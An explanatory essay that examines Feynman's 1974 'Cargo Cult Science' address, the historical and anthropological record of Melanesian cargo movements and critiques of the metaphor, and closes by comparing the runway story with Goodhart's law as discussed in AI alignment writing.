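# Feynman's "Cargo Cult Science" as a Parable of Optimizing Appearances

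## Feynman's 1974 address and its examples

"Cargo cult science" is the physicist Richard Feynman's name for work that follows the apparent forms of scientific investigation but lacks something essential. He introduced the term in a speech to the graduating class of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on 14 June 1974. The label "cargo cult" first appeared in print in 1945. It refers to a variety of social and religious movements in Melanesia, in the south-west Pacific, whose members sought "cargo" (goods, money, dignity or autonomy) through ritual and spiritual help. In the popular version, which Feynman told, islanders who had watched planes bring supplies during the Second World War built copies of the runways and waited for the planes to return.

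Feynman had won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1965 and taught theoretical physics at Caltech. The students picked him as their speaker, according to Caltech News (1974). The printed programme, Caltech's *Eightieth Annual Commencement* (1974), lists his talk as "Unscientific Evidence". The talk got its familiar title that June, when the magazine *Engineering and Science* published the text as *Cargo Cult Science* (1974). A revised version closed his 1985 memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, and reached far more people. Most of the revisions are cuts, but one changes a date.

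### The argument

Feynman began with the rule of trying an idea to see if it works and dropping it if it doesn't. He had been amusing himself by looking into claims that fail this test. Uri Geller, who said he could bend keys by rubbing them, had failed to bend one for him, even under running water in a hotel bathroom. Feynman then turned to more widely believed examples of "science that isn't science", in education and crime. He said that reading scores kept falling or barely rose despite the many schools of reading methods, and that all the theory about how to treat criminals had brought no progress in reducing crime. Yet teachers with sensible ideas of their own, he said, still gave way to the experts.

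Feynman's opening is thinly supported by the standard he was about to set. He gave no figures for any of these claims, and he didn't ask whether something other than bad methods, such as a change in who took the tests, might have affected the scores.

Feynman then described islanders who light fires along the sides of a runway and seat a man in a wooden hut, with wooden pieces on his head for headphones and bamboo bars for antennas. The form is perfect, but no planes land. Feynman gave no source for this account, and anthropologists dispute it.

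Feynman admitted that saying what essential thing was missing was about as hard as explaining to the islanders how to get some wealth into their system, and that better-shaped earphones would not be enough. He named "one feature" that is generally missing, which he called scientific integrity, but this is much weaker than a definition. He also granted that much of the trouble in these fields comes from the difficulty of the subject.

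The address contains a test of results, which is whether the planes land, and a test of conduct, which is integrity. A researcher can pass one and fail the other. Someone honest who works on a hard question may get nowhere for a whole career, and someone careless may turn out to be right. Low reading scores therefore don't prove, on their own, that the people who study reading are fooling themselves.

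### What integrity demands

Integrity in Feynman's sense requires more than not lying. Feynman asks experimenters to report everything that might make their result invalid, including other causes that could explain it and how they ruled those causes out. Theorists should report the facts that disagree with a theory along with those that agree. A theory should also get something right beyond the observations that suggested it, since a theory built to fit ten observations will fit them whether or not it is true.

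Feynman also said that a scientist who sets out to test an idea should publish the result whichever way it comes out. If scientists publish only favourable results, the literature will look favourable regardless of the facts. He applied this to government advice too. If a senator's adviser finds that drilling should happen in another state and the finding is not published, the senator is using the adviser.

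Feynman illustrated the gap between honesty and integrity with an advertising claim he had heard the night before, that Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. The claim was true, but no oil soaks through food at a certain temperature, and at another temperature they all do, including Wesson. A listener would conclude that Wesson differs from its rivals, although the advertisement never stated this and a fact-checker would find nothing false in it. The only way to correct that impression is to add the fact about temperature, which the advertiser has every reason to leave out.

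Anyone standing by a runway can see that no plane has come, but the reader of a scientific paper sees only what its author chose to include, not the discarded runs or untested alternatives. That is presumably why Feynman put the burden of noticing what is missing on the researcher, and why he called the researcher "the easiest person to fool". He also expected other experimenters to repeat the work and find out whether it was right, though several of his own examples concern people who would not or could not repeat it.

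### The electron's charge after Millikan

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing tiny charged oil drops as they moved through air between two metal plates, with and without a voltage across them. To calculate the charge from these timings, he used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that later measurements of the charge were each a little bigger than the last until they settled at a higher number. He said this was because physicists who got a value well above Millikan's hunted for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a value close to his didn't look so hard.

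Feynman was right about the error. NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces an account that gives Millikan's final value, from 1917, as 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, or about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value, exact by definition since 2019, is 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, about 0.6 percent higher. According to the same account, the gap came mainly from the viscosity figure, which was wrong because of a subtle mistake by one of Millikan's students.

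The staircase is another matter. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values that its author could track down. These are all the entries up to 1935:

| Year | Reported by | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) | Gap to modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913, 1917 | Millikan | 1.5920 | −0.64% |
| 1928 | Wadlund | 1.5924 | −0.61% |
| 1929 | Birge (a review) | 1.5911 | −0.69% |
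| 1929 | Bäcklin | 1.5988 | −0.21% |
| 1931 | Bearden | 1.6031 | +0.06% |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | 1.6028 | +0.04% |
| 1935 | Bearden | 1.6023 | +0.01% |
| 1935 | Söderman | 1.6030 | +0.05% |

The collection has no measurements between 1917 and 1928. Of the next three, one matches Millikan's value, another is two thirds of the way from his value to the modern one, and the third is above the modern value. In 1936 one result was well above the modern value and another was below Millikan's. The collection is incomplete, and no table would include results that researchers discarded. But Feynman's claim was about published values, and the ones collected here do not rise gradually.

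A new method led physicists to revise Millikan's value for the electron's charge. They measured the electric charge needed to deposit a mole of a substance by electrolysis and divided it by the number of atoms in a mole, which they got from X-ray studies of crystals. Unlike Millikan's method, this one doesn't depend on the viscosity of air. According to NIST, the disagreement between the two methods exposed the error in Millikan's viscosity figure, and his data agreed with the X-ray result once recalculated with the correct figure. At least one physicist took up the subject because of this disagreement, as he explains in *Pilgrims' progress in search of the fundamental constants* (Physics Today, 1965). If Millikan's number did influence anyone, the most likely case is Wadlund's 1928 value, an X-ray result that matched Millikan's without sharing his source of error. SciPython counts only two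 experiments that didn't use oil drops but seem tied to the low figure, and the error bar of one of them reaches the modern value.

Feynman could have chosen a better example of expectation bias than the electron's charge. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, describes how Einstein and de Haas set out in 1915 to measure the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02. The correct value is roughly 2. An American physicist, Barnett, had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported something between 1.1 and 1.4. Published values for the speed of light also show the bias, clustering around one number for years and then jumping to a new one, often by many error bars. So the bias is real, even though the measured values of the electron's charge didn't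 climb step by step as Feynman described. They came closer to clustering and then jumping, as the values for the speed of light did.

Feynman's closing reassurance in this part of the address, that "now we don't have that kind of a disease", is the line that has held up worst. One of Jeng's graphs shows measurements of a quantity in particle physics, written |η₊₋|, that differ systematically before and after 1973, the year before Feynman spoke. Physicists have since found remedies that depend less on a person's character. When a group under Fairbank reported electric charges close to one third of the electron's, as the quark theory predicted, critics suspected that the group's expectations had influenced the calculations. The group added a secret random number to the data and removed it only after finishing all the calculations. The values near one third disappeared, and the new values of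 0.189 and 0.253 fitted no major theory.

Millikan is an awkward hero for the story. He wrote that his paper covered every drop he had studied over sixty consecutive days, but his notebook shows that he left some out. He discarded a few because their charge was too far from what he believed, which Jeng thinks appears to cross into fraud. Ashworth, in *Robert Millikan*, reports that historians have largely cleared him, because the excluded drops were uncertain and restoring them hardly changes the answer. By Feynman's standard, leaving out drops can be good practice, but Millikan was wrong to tell readers that none were missing, because they then could not judge the omissions for themselves.

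### The rats and the sound of the floor

The experiment Feynman admired most was one with rats that he said a man named Young ran in 1937. Young built a long corridor with doors along both sides. The rats came in through one side, and the food was behind a door on the other. Young wanted them to learn to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in, but they went straight to the door where the food had been the time before. He repainted the doors so that they matched, used chemicals to change the smell after each run, and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't steer by the laboratory lights. The rats still found the same door, because they were going by the sound of the floor, and Young could stop this only by setting the corridor in sand. Feynman said later researchers ignored this work because Young had discovered what you have to control to learn anything about rats,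 rather than anything about the rats themselves.

Nobody has found a study by a Young that fits Feynman's description. Gwern's *Feynman’s Maze-Running Story*, an independent researcher's account of a search that ran on and off for more than a decade, rules out the obvious candidate, Paul Thomas Young, a well-known animal psychologist with a Cornell doctorate. He was already a senior figure by 1937, and a search of his publications found no experiment with sand. The breakthrough came in 2023, when a reader named Frederic Bush searched without the surname and found work from the University of Michigan. John F. Shepard, who ran maze research there for decades, had concluded that rats could hear their own footsteps resonate differently on different parts of the floor. In a 1931 master's thesis, his student Quin Curtis covered the concrete floor with an inch and a half of sand, and the rats did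 substantially worse. A doctoral thesis followed in 1936.

Gwern concludes that "Mr. Young" was probably Curtis. The shared details of sand and sound make that persuasive, but the name remains unexplained, and Curtis's mazes, with their repeated junctions and turns, don't obviously match the corridor of doors that Feynman described.

If the identification is right, Feynman was also right that hardly anybody cited the work, but his explanation for the neglect holds up less well. Shepard was a perfectionist who published almost nothing, contrary to Feynman's own rule about publishing, so most psychologists had little of his work to cite. When he finally submitted a monograph in 1959, the editor rejected it because floor cues had been known for a long time. Not everyone went on running rats in the same old way, either. Marvin Minsky, who had spent time in B. F. Skinner's Harvard laboratory as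 an undergraduate, recalled in 1993 that Skinner had moved his animals into sealed, soundproof boxes to shut out stray cues of this kind.

The lesson about controls doesn't depend on Young's experiment. Gwern also relays a case from Nicholas Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford, where rats seemed to be navigating a maze by subtle differences of colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

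### Repeating the earlier experiment

Feynman said that when he was at Cornell, a psychology student told him about an experiment she was planning. Others had found that rats do A under circumstances X, and she wanted to see if they would still do A under circumstances Y. He told her to repeat the first experiment in her own laboratory and get A under X before switching to Y. Otherwise, if the rats behaved differently, she couldn't know whether the cause was Y or some difference between the two laboratories. Her professor refused, saying that the experiment had already been done and she would be wasting her time.

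The magazine text dates this to "about 1935 or so", which can't be right. Feynman took his first degree, at MIT, in 1939, according to a speaker announcement from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1968), and was at Cornell from 1945 to 1950, according to Gwern. The later text of the address changes the date to "about 1947 or so" and drops his remark that he didn't remember the experiment in detail.

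The case for a control run would hold whatever the date, and even if Feynman had invented the student. But his next claim, that psychology's general policy at the time seems to have been not to repeat experiments, depends on his memory. The support for it is one professor's reply, which the disappointed student retold to Feynman and he recalled more than twenty-five years later.

Feynman found the same fault in his own field. At the National Accelerator Laboratory, an experimenter had used deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, and needed to compare his results with those for light hydrogen. He took the light-hydrogen data from someone else's experiment on different apparatus, because he couldn't get machine time for a run that wouldn't produce a new result. Feynman had only heard about this and named neither the person nor the experiment, so the story is hard to check. It is arguably a better illustration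 than the Cornell story, because this experimenter apparently understood what was missing, but the people who allotted machine time kept him from doing it.

### Rhine and the choice of students

The last examples come from parapsychology. J. B. Rhine had founded an institute in Durham, North Carolina, to study extrasensory perception (ESP), such as the supposed ability to read minds. Feynman said, without citing studies, that as critics and the parapsychologists themselves pointed out flaws and the techniques improved, the effects shrank until they gradually disappeared. That is what one would expect if the flaws had been producing the effects. A real but weak effect could also look smaller once the errors that inflated it were gone, so the disappearance is stronger evidence than the shrinking that the flaws were responsible.

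Feynman then turned to a man, whom he did not name, who had called repeatability an irrelevant demand. On resigning as director of the institute, the man had advised his successors to train only students who had shown they could get results. Suppose that ESP does not exist and that a hundred students each take a test that one person in twenty passes by luck. About five will pass. An institute that trains only those five will be staffed by people with a record of success but no ESP. The policy also keeps anyone who gets results reliably through carelessness or dishonesty.

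That same summer the institute had a case of the last kind. TIME's *The Psychic Scandal* reported that Walter J. Levy Jr., its recently appointed 26-year-old director, had resigned after admitting that he had falsified experimental results. Nothing shows that Feynman had Levy in mind. In the field's favour, the encyclopedia entry *Levy, Walter J., Jr. (ca. 1948-)* reports that another parapsychologist, Helmut Schmidt, had tried to replicate Levy's work as early as 1972 and got no positive result, and that Rhine himself made the falsification public.

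Just before some closing advice about preparing a talk, Feynman told the graduates he hoped they would be somewhere they were free to keep this kind of integrity, without having to give it up for a position or financial support. This wish is a little at odds with the rest of the speech, which had treated integrity mostly as a matter of personal care. The physicist at the accelerator, for example, would not have had the machine time even if he had been as careful as possible.

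## The Melanesian movements and the anthropologists' criticism

The Melanesian movements are older than the wartime planes that begin Feynman's story. Followers of the best-known early one, which dates from about 1919, were waiting for a ship more than twenty years before American troops built airfields in the region.

### Colonial rule and the secret of the cargo

By 1900 Germany, Britain and the Netherlands had divided New Guinea between them, and Australia later took over the British and German parts. Ken Shirriff, who usually blogs about old computer hardware, went through decades of reports for *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025). Much of his account of the background concerns labour. Recruiters kidnapped islanders to work on plantations abroad. Employers could legally flog their workers until 1919. Most villagers could pay the head tax only by working for Europeans,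 and a 1924 report said the tax was meant mainly to create this need for money rather than to raise revenue.

Missionaries taught Melanesians nearly all they were told about European life, and they put religion at the centre of it. This fitted the existing belief that gardening or sailing a canoe took ritual as well as work. In *Cargo Cults of Melanesia* (Scientific American, 1959), the British anthropologist Peter Worsley wrote that villagers then accepted Christianity and expected the cargo to come, but it didn't. As far as they could see, white men did no work, but wrote on scraps of paper and received shiploads of goods. Shirriff adds that when a complicated machine broke, the local Europeans couldn't mend it and had to ship it away.

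Nobody in the villages had seen a factory, so it made sense to think that the ancestors were making the goods for their descendants and that Europeans were intercepting them. One story was that missionaries had removed the first pages of the Bible to hide the secret of the goods. In the Madang district, after some forty years of missions, people went together to petition for the secret.

### Vailala, Tanna and the Miyanmin airstrip

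The movement of about 1919 began around Vailala, on the Gulf of Papua. People there said that the spirits of their ancestors had appeared and told them that all the flour, rice and tobacco belonged to New Guineans. They said the white men would soon have to leave, and a large ship would bring back the dead with quantities of cargo. Villagers put up flagpoles and set long tables with flowers in bottles, like European dining tables, and men sat motionless with their backs to the tables. The anthropologist Lamont Lindstrom writes in *Cargo cults* (2018) that villagers also gave up the male initiation ceremony, destroyed ritual objects, and took up marching and ecstatic dancing.

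So people at Vailala did imitate, but they copied the daily life of colonial officials. The name "Vailala Madness" also came from officials. F. E. Williams, who investigated in 1922 and adopted the name, was the government's anthropologist, so much of what we know about the movement comes from the administration its followers hoped would leave.

On Tanna, in the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu), a shadowy figure called John Frum appeared in the late 1930s. He told people to return to their original lands and to resume dancing and drinking kava, a mildly psychoactive drink that men used to commune with their ancestors and that Presbyterian missionaries had tried to ban. Lindstrom reports that John Frum also foretold American help, and in 1942 US forces landed in the islands and set up bases. The accounts of Tanna that Lindstrom and Shirriff cite date from 1952 or later, so people may have made the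 prophecy more accurate in hindsight. But Worsley reports that American soldiers landing in the New Hebrides found islanders already at work on airfields, roads and docks, for ships and planes that they expected from "Rusefel", the friendly king of America. If he is right, these islanders began building before the planes came, whereas in the popular version they began afterwards.

Followers of the movement on Tanna drilled with bamboo rifles and raised red flags from American ammunition dumps. The movement has lasted, and over the years its talk of cargo shifted from money and goods to local autonomy and then to development projects. When David Attenborough visited for a documentary in 1960, he asked one of the leaders whether nineteen years wasn't a long time to wait for John Frum, and the man replied that Christians had been waiting two thousand years for Christ.

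The third case, which ended differently, concerns the Miyanmin of the New Guinea mountains. Most of them live at about 1,000 metres, according to the encyclopedia entry *Miyanmin*. In 1966 they cut an airstrip out of the forest with hand tools. A patrol came across it and it turned out to be usable, so Baptist missionaries began landing every month with medicine and goods for a store. Shirriff, who found the case in a single source, repeats its comment that the project would have counted as a cargo cult if it had failed.

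There are recent parallels. Glass (2025), writing for the mission airline MAF, reports that the people of Dimanbil worked on a runway with bush knives and sticks for nearly forty years before an MAF plane landed there in late 2023. In another report, Glass (2025) describes a 516-metre strip that villagers cut by hand at Moka, in Gulf Province, where the Vailala movement had arisen a century earlier.

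A level strip of cleared ground is a real runway, no matter who clears it or why. The Miyanmin succeeded because someone with an aeroplane had a reason to land. Before then, a visitor would have had trouble telling their airstrip from those where no aeroplane ever landed.

### Rival explanations

Early observers thought that followers of the movements wanted the goods themselves. In 1948 the anthropologist Lucy Mair called the motive "hopeless envy" of European living standards, and on that view a little schooling in hard work and manufacturing would cure it. Kenelm Burridge, who did fieldwork in the Madang region in the 1950s, thought the main theme was moral. In his account, Australians mostly treated New Guineans as animals or children, and New Guineans wanted to become new men.

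Others looked to Melanesian culture for an explanation. Peter Lawrence's 1964 study of Madang began with the local view of the cosmos. Later writers pointed to the beliefs that production needs help from spirits and that wealth confers standing, and to a style of leadership that left room for prophets. A few went further and diagnosed paranoia or schizophrenia, which was little better than the earlier label "Madness".

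A third group saw the movements as anti-colonial politics. Jean Guiart called them "forerunners of Melanesian nationalism" in 1951. Worsley argued that they united villages that had been hostile to one another, and he predicted in 1959 that councils and trade unions would take over the movements' role. His prediction has held up well, since few new movements of the classic kind appeared after most of the colonies became independent in the 1970s.

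The decline doesn't show that Worsley's theory is right, because other theories predict it too. Sackett proposed in 1974 that movements broke out at a middle distance from colonial power. Remote villages had little reason for resentment, and villages near the colonial centres could get the goods and learn how the system worked. Villages in between faced colonial interference without getting these benefits. He also expected more outbreaks where local leaders were weak. By the 1970s distances had shrunk and authority had grown stronger, so his theory, like Worsley's, predicts that the movements would fade.

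These explanations are more compatible than they seem. In *A Note on Cargo Cults and Cultural Constructions of Change*, Nancy McDowell (1988) points out that poverty and colonial oppression explain why people wanted change, but not how they pursued it. Among the Bun, whom she studied, change is always sudden and total. They planted each new cash crop enthusiastically, expecting it to transform their lives, and lost interest when the harvest brought in only a little money. People in the Dreikikir area did the same with rice in the 1950s. Marketing problems ruined the project, and in 1956 a movement spread through the area, with marching, frenetic dancing and attempts to contact the dead. Both the farming and the ritual counted as "work". The people of Dreikikir had tried the approved route to wealth first, so it seems wrong to say that they simply needed to learn the value of hard work.

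### The label and Feynman's picture

"Cargo cult" began as an insult. Norris Mervyn Bird, an "old Territories resident", used it in the November 1945 issue of *Pacific Islands Monthly*, a colonial news magazine, to warn of unrest after the war. He blamed the missionaries' teaching of equality and "its resulting sense of injustice". Within a few years, Mair and other Australia-based anthropologists took up the term and also applied it to earlier movements, including Vailala. By 1979 one author had counted 185 cargo cults.

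Other writers applied the term "cargo cult" to science before Feynman did. Aubin (2025), in *Is Small Science Cargo Cult?*, found the comparison in a 1961 article in *Science* by the historian Hunter Dupree. Dupree complained that people who knew science only through its finished products were like islanders who built bamboo antennas on their huts to summon a messiah bringing cargo. Derek Price borrowed the term from Dupree for his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*.

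Nobody knows where Feynman got his version, and the three suggested sources are guesses based on resemblance and timing. Shirriff suspects *Mondo Cane*, a 1962 film of supposedly real and shocking scenes from around the world. Its last segment shows New Guineans with a bamboo aeroplane on a mountaintop runway, bamboo control towers, and torches lit at nightfall. Shirriff thinks the film-makers staged it. A cinema in Los Angeles, 11 miles from Caltech, showed the film on 3 April 1974, about ten weeks before the address, but Shirriff has no evidence that Feynman went. He also suggests Marvin Harris's *Cows, Pigs, Wars and Witches*, which came out in 1974 and describes a very similar airstrip. Aubin suggests Worsley's 1959 article.

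The separate details of Feynman's picture vary a good deal in how well the reports support them:

| Detail in Feynman's telling | Nearest report of a real case | Nearest popular source |
|---|---|---|
| Runways | Airfields in the New Hebrides before US troops landed; strips in the New Guinea rainforest (TIME, 1971) | *Mondo Cane*; Harris |
| Fires along the runway | None that Shirriff cites | Torches in *Mondo Cane*; a bonfire in Harris |
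| A controller in a hut, with wooden headphones | None that Shirriff cites | Harris's man in a radio shack, with a tin-can microphone |
| Bamboo antennas | A "wireless house" 42 feet across, with a rope aerial, which a patrol found in 1943 | Dupree; Harris's antenna of string and vines |

The antennas are well documented, and descriptions of them were published before *Mondo Cane* was made, so that part of the story can't have started with the film. But their purpose was different from the one in Feynman's story. The villagers who built the wireless house told the patrol that it would receive news of the return of Jesus, who would give them weapons to overthrow white rule. Harris's account is a closer match for Feynman's man in the hut.

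Shirriff found mock aeroplanes the hardest to trace. An extensive search gave him only a few examples, including a "crude wooden airplane" in a 1968 National Geographic book, a plane-shaped storehouse from 1950, and a small red model that Attenborough filmed on Tanna. This counts against the popular version of the story more than against Feynman, who never mentioned a mock plane. Many of the photographs that accompany the story online, including in articles about the folly of copying without understanding, show unrelated objects. One shows a plane from a Japanese straw festival, and another shows a Soviet wind-tunnel model.

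Feynman's islanders are a composite with some real parts. His larger mistake was to leave out the ancestors, the missionaries and the colonial government. Without them, the runway looks like a misunderstanding of how planes work.

### Three objections and their critics

McDowell wrote that "cargo cults do not exist", meaning that they are not a separate kind of thing. She took the argument from Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had said the same of totemism. On this argument, anthropologists pick out a few features, group them under a name, and then find the result mysterious because they have cut it off from the rest of people's lives. Her best evidence is that observers often disagreed about what they were seeing. In the Purari delta, patrol officers thought the Tommy Kabu movement was a dangerous cult, while their superiors saw it as economic development. On the island of Karavar, an anthropologist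 called a movement a cargo cult, but its leaders called it business. Martha Kaplan argued that Fiji's Tuka movement was neither cargo nor cult, and Elfriede Hermann proposed printing the term crossed out to mark the concept as inadequate.

These cases show that the category has blurred edges, as many useful categories do. McDowell's replacement, an "episodic" idea of change that she finds in several Melanesian societies, also puts different peoples under one heading. Ton Otto and Marc Tabani have both defended the label. Lindstrom quotes Holger Jebens's reply that the confusing reality behind it can't exist "in the minds of Western observers alone". That seems right, but it establishes only that something happened, which McDowell never denied. The part of her objection that survives is a problem for anyone who uses the image, because the line between imitation and real enterprise in Melanesia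 often depended on the observer.

The political objection to the term "cargo cult" is that it makes serious movements look silly. Maasina Rule, on the island of Malaita, was labeled a cargo cult, but Roger Keesing and others argued that it was a nationalist movement with minor spiritual elements. In the 1960s, islanders on New Hanover raised $2,000 to "buy" President Johnson. The anthropologist Billings studied this apparent delusion in depth and called the resulting book *Cargo Cult as Theater: Political Performance in the Pacific*. The objection still applies in West Papua, which Indonesia annexed in 1962. Lindstrom warns that calling the independence movements there cargoistic undercuts their legitimacy.

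Some defenders think this overcorrects. In *'Cargo Cults', Chance, and Conspiracy*, Michael French Smith (2021) accepts replacing "cargo cult" with "cargo millenarianism", but he insists that the goods mattered. His evidence comes from Manus, where Paliau Maloat led a programme of social reform after the war. Margaret Mead went there in 1953 and wrote a book about a society modernising itself. Her assistant Theodore Schwartz stayed on and learned that many of Paliau's followers had been expecting the ancestors to return with unlimited goods. During an earlier outbreak, people had thrown their belongings into the sea and even destroyed the canoes they needed for fishing. They had kept all this from Mead, and she hadn't pressed them. Schwartz remarked that people would have been badly disappointed if the ancestors had returned without goods.

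Manus is good evidence against the idea that cargo was always a symbol of something more respectable. Paliau's followers could want tinned food as well as self-government. But the movement there was not only about goods. Paliau brought hostile villages together, and he later served two terms in the territory's House of Assembly.

Lindstrom's own objection concerns the people who tell the story. In *Even More Strange Stories of Desire* (2013), he collects things that writers have called cargo cults, including American peace activism, tourism, and baseball's fondness for pitchers who finish the game. He argues that the story appeals to Westerners because it is a thinly disguised picture of their own desire, which no purchase satisfies. This would explain why the story spread as the movements declined, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. It also fits Feynman poorly, because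 he was interested in procedures that look right but don't work. Scientists and programmers may simply have wanted a short name for such procedures.

Lindstrom has firmer evidence of the story's effects in Melanesia. Some John Frum supporters now earn a little money by performing as cargo cultists for tourists, so a recent photograph of men marching on Tanna may partly show what visitors expect to see.

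### Higgs and Gelman on the metaphor

In *Interrogating the "cargo cult science" metaphor* (2025), the statisticians Megan Higgs and Andrew Gelman criticize the metaphor's use in science. They agree that the term has been a useful, catchy label for research that goes through the motions, but they first object that the two halves of the comparison don't match. Feynman said that cargo cult science generally lacks integrity, yet no amount of honesty or openness would have given the islanders the technology they lacked. Taken in full, the parallel implies that the islanders failed because they weren't honest enough with themselves.

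Some readers replied that Feynman did not imply this, since he accused only the scientists of lacking integrity. His text supports them. He said the islanders were "doing everything right" in form, and that their difficulty was how to get some wealth into their system. He brought up integrity only when he turned to research. Gelman has acknowledged that this may be what Feynman meant, and says that he and Higgs were more concerned with how people use the term today.

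The reply clears Feynman of insulting the islanders, but it also shows a limit of his story. The story vividly illustrates correct form without results, but it does not support his claim that the missing ingredient is integrity, because by his own account the islanders lacked something else. A follower at Vailala or on Tanna might have been completely sincere, reported every failure, and still received no cargo.

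Higgs and Gelman also complain that the label shifts from criticising a field's methods to criticising the people who use them. A researcher who learned a bad statistical routine from teachers and journals hears an accusation of bad character and gets no help with measurement or study design. Feynman's address encourages this shift, although his accelerator story shows that he also saw the role of institutions. But blaming only "the system" would excuse careless researchers too easily, since others do careful work under the same pressures.

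In a follow-up, *Freakonomics, Nudge, etc.*, Gelman adds that the islanders were cut off from Western society, whereas many producers of junk science teach at leading universities and get friendly coverage in the national press. They also know enough about real science to write papers that journals accept. Aubin finds a closer likeness in small research groups that copy the grant-writing style and buzzwords of big science because their funding depends on it. These groups understand what they are imitating, and they sometimes get the money. Gelman considers "ritualistic", "parasitic" and "mimicry" science as replacement terms, then a comparison with professional wrestling, but is still looking for a good analogy at the end.

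## Goodhart's law and the imitation runway in writing about AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Much of the difficulty comes from proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure directly. Nobody can write "be helpful and truthful" as a formula, so developers train a model towards something a computer can calculate, such as a prediction of how highly human judges would rate its answers. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimize for the proxy. Some writers on AI connect this law with Feynman's islanders, though the two overlap less than one might expect.

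Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the original version, in which the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The Inexact Sciences credits the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist of Melanesia. The standard illustration on LessWrong, a forum that carries a lot of alignment writing, is the story in its *Goodhart's Law* of a Soviet factory that officials grade on how many shoes it makes, and which produces large numbers of tiny, useless ones.

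### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which a proxy and its goal come apart:

- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. The student with the top mark in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next.
- Extremal Goodhart: the proxy tracked the goal under ordinary conditions, and optimization pushes beyond them. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
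- Causal Goodhart: someone acts on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. A teacher who raises the grades in the register has taught nobody anything.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with other aims exploits the proxy by which others judge it. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

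Regressional and extremal failures can happen when someone merely chooses among existing options by score. A causal failure happens only when someone intervenes by changing the score itself or something connected to it.

### Seeing a fire and lighting one

The runway in the popular version fits causal Goodhart. Suppose that a wartime air base follows a flight schedule the islanders never see, and that the crew lights signal fires on the days when a plane is due. An islander keeps a record for the last thirty days of the war and the first thirty days after it. The numbers are invented:

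| Period | Fires | Days | Days with a plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Crew lights them | 20 | 20 |
| War | None | 10 | 0 |
| After the war | Islanders light them | 20 | 0 |
| After the war | None | 10 | 0 |

During the war, the fires were an excellent proxy for landings. An islander who walked to the airstrip on seeing smoke would find a plane every time. But the schedule caused both the fires and the landings, so lighting an extra fire would not have brought an extra plane. If the islanders had lit fires every day of the war, planes would still have come on only twenty days out of thirty. In the notation of causal inference, the wartime value of P(plane | fire) is 1, while P(plane | do(fire)) is 2/3, the same as the overall frequency of landings. Here "do" means that someone lights the fire regardless of the schedule.

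The post-war rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the end of the war would have stopped the flights with or without fires. A better experiment would have been to light a fire on one of the ten quiet days during the war. The example also omits that real fires can help cause a landing when a plane is already overhead, because a pilot arriving at dusk may need them to find the strip.

### Where the story and the law part

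The islanders can see that no plane has landed. In a typical Goodhart failure, people are watching the proxy, and it is going up, as the shoe factory's output figures do every month. The popular version would be that kind of story if a headman reported the number of fires to a distant office that never asked about planes.

The islanders don't need to optimize very hard to fail. One hut and one fire are enough for the story, and a hundred fires wouldn't make the failure worse. Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, say that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how hard the proxy is optimized, which is why they think the law matters so much for AI.

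Goodhart's law can also apply when nobody is confused. The cobra breeders understood the reward scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the case of a planner who builds so many windmills in a windy place that the wind drops. The planner's figures may have been correct until the windmills went up. By contrast, the popular version of the cargo cult story depends on the islanders misunderstanding why planes come.

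Two other passages of Feynman's address fit Goodhart's law better than the runway does. One is his story of a physicist who couldn't get accelerator time for a comparison run because it wouldn't produce a new result. New results per hour of machine time is a reasonable proxy for what a laboratory learns, but it doesn't count comparison runs. If experimenters plan their work around that proxy, the number of results can rise while each becomes less trustworthy.

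The advice to train only students who had already got results in parapsychology is an almost pure case of regressional Goodhart. If extrasensory perception does not exist, a student's score is all error. If the institute retested the five students who had passed by luck, there would be about a 77 percent chance that none of them would pass again. Without a retest, the institute might never find out that they had passed by luck, whereas the islanders could see that no planes were landing.

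### Researchers as the imitators

*Paper reading as a Cargo Cult*, a 2022 LessWrong post, applies the cargo cult comparison to reading groups for people who hope to work on alignment. The writer admits to having belonged to such a group. Members vote on a paper, read it, discuss it until everyone says they understand it, and start again. The writer finds some merit in the discussion and almost none in the rest. Voting favours mainstream papers, so it steers the group towards directions that plenty of people are already working on. The writer suggests starting from what you know and following it, even when the result looks strange to others.

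Some commenters disagreed. One described skimming fashionable papers on image-generating neural networks for years. A famous paper's citations led this commenter to an obscure one that explained how to train such networks reliably, and in 2022 the commenter needed that method to convert one kind of medical scan into another. Another said that ignoring other people's work had usually meant reinventing what already existed, slowly and badly. On the other side, a commenter recalled the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advising new graduate students to attack a problem for months before reading about it.

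The commenters have the stronger argument, at least about the label. Reading is part of doing research, while wooden headphones play no part in aviation. The post also has no equivalent of the planes that never landed, which showed that the islanders' ritual had failed. Alignment has no agreed sign of success, so a reading group that will never contribute anything can look much like a serious research group that hasn't succeeded yet.

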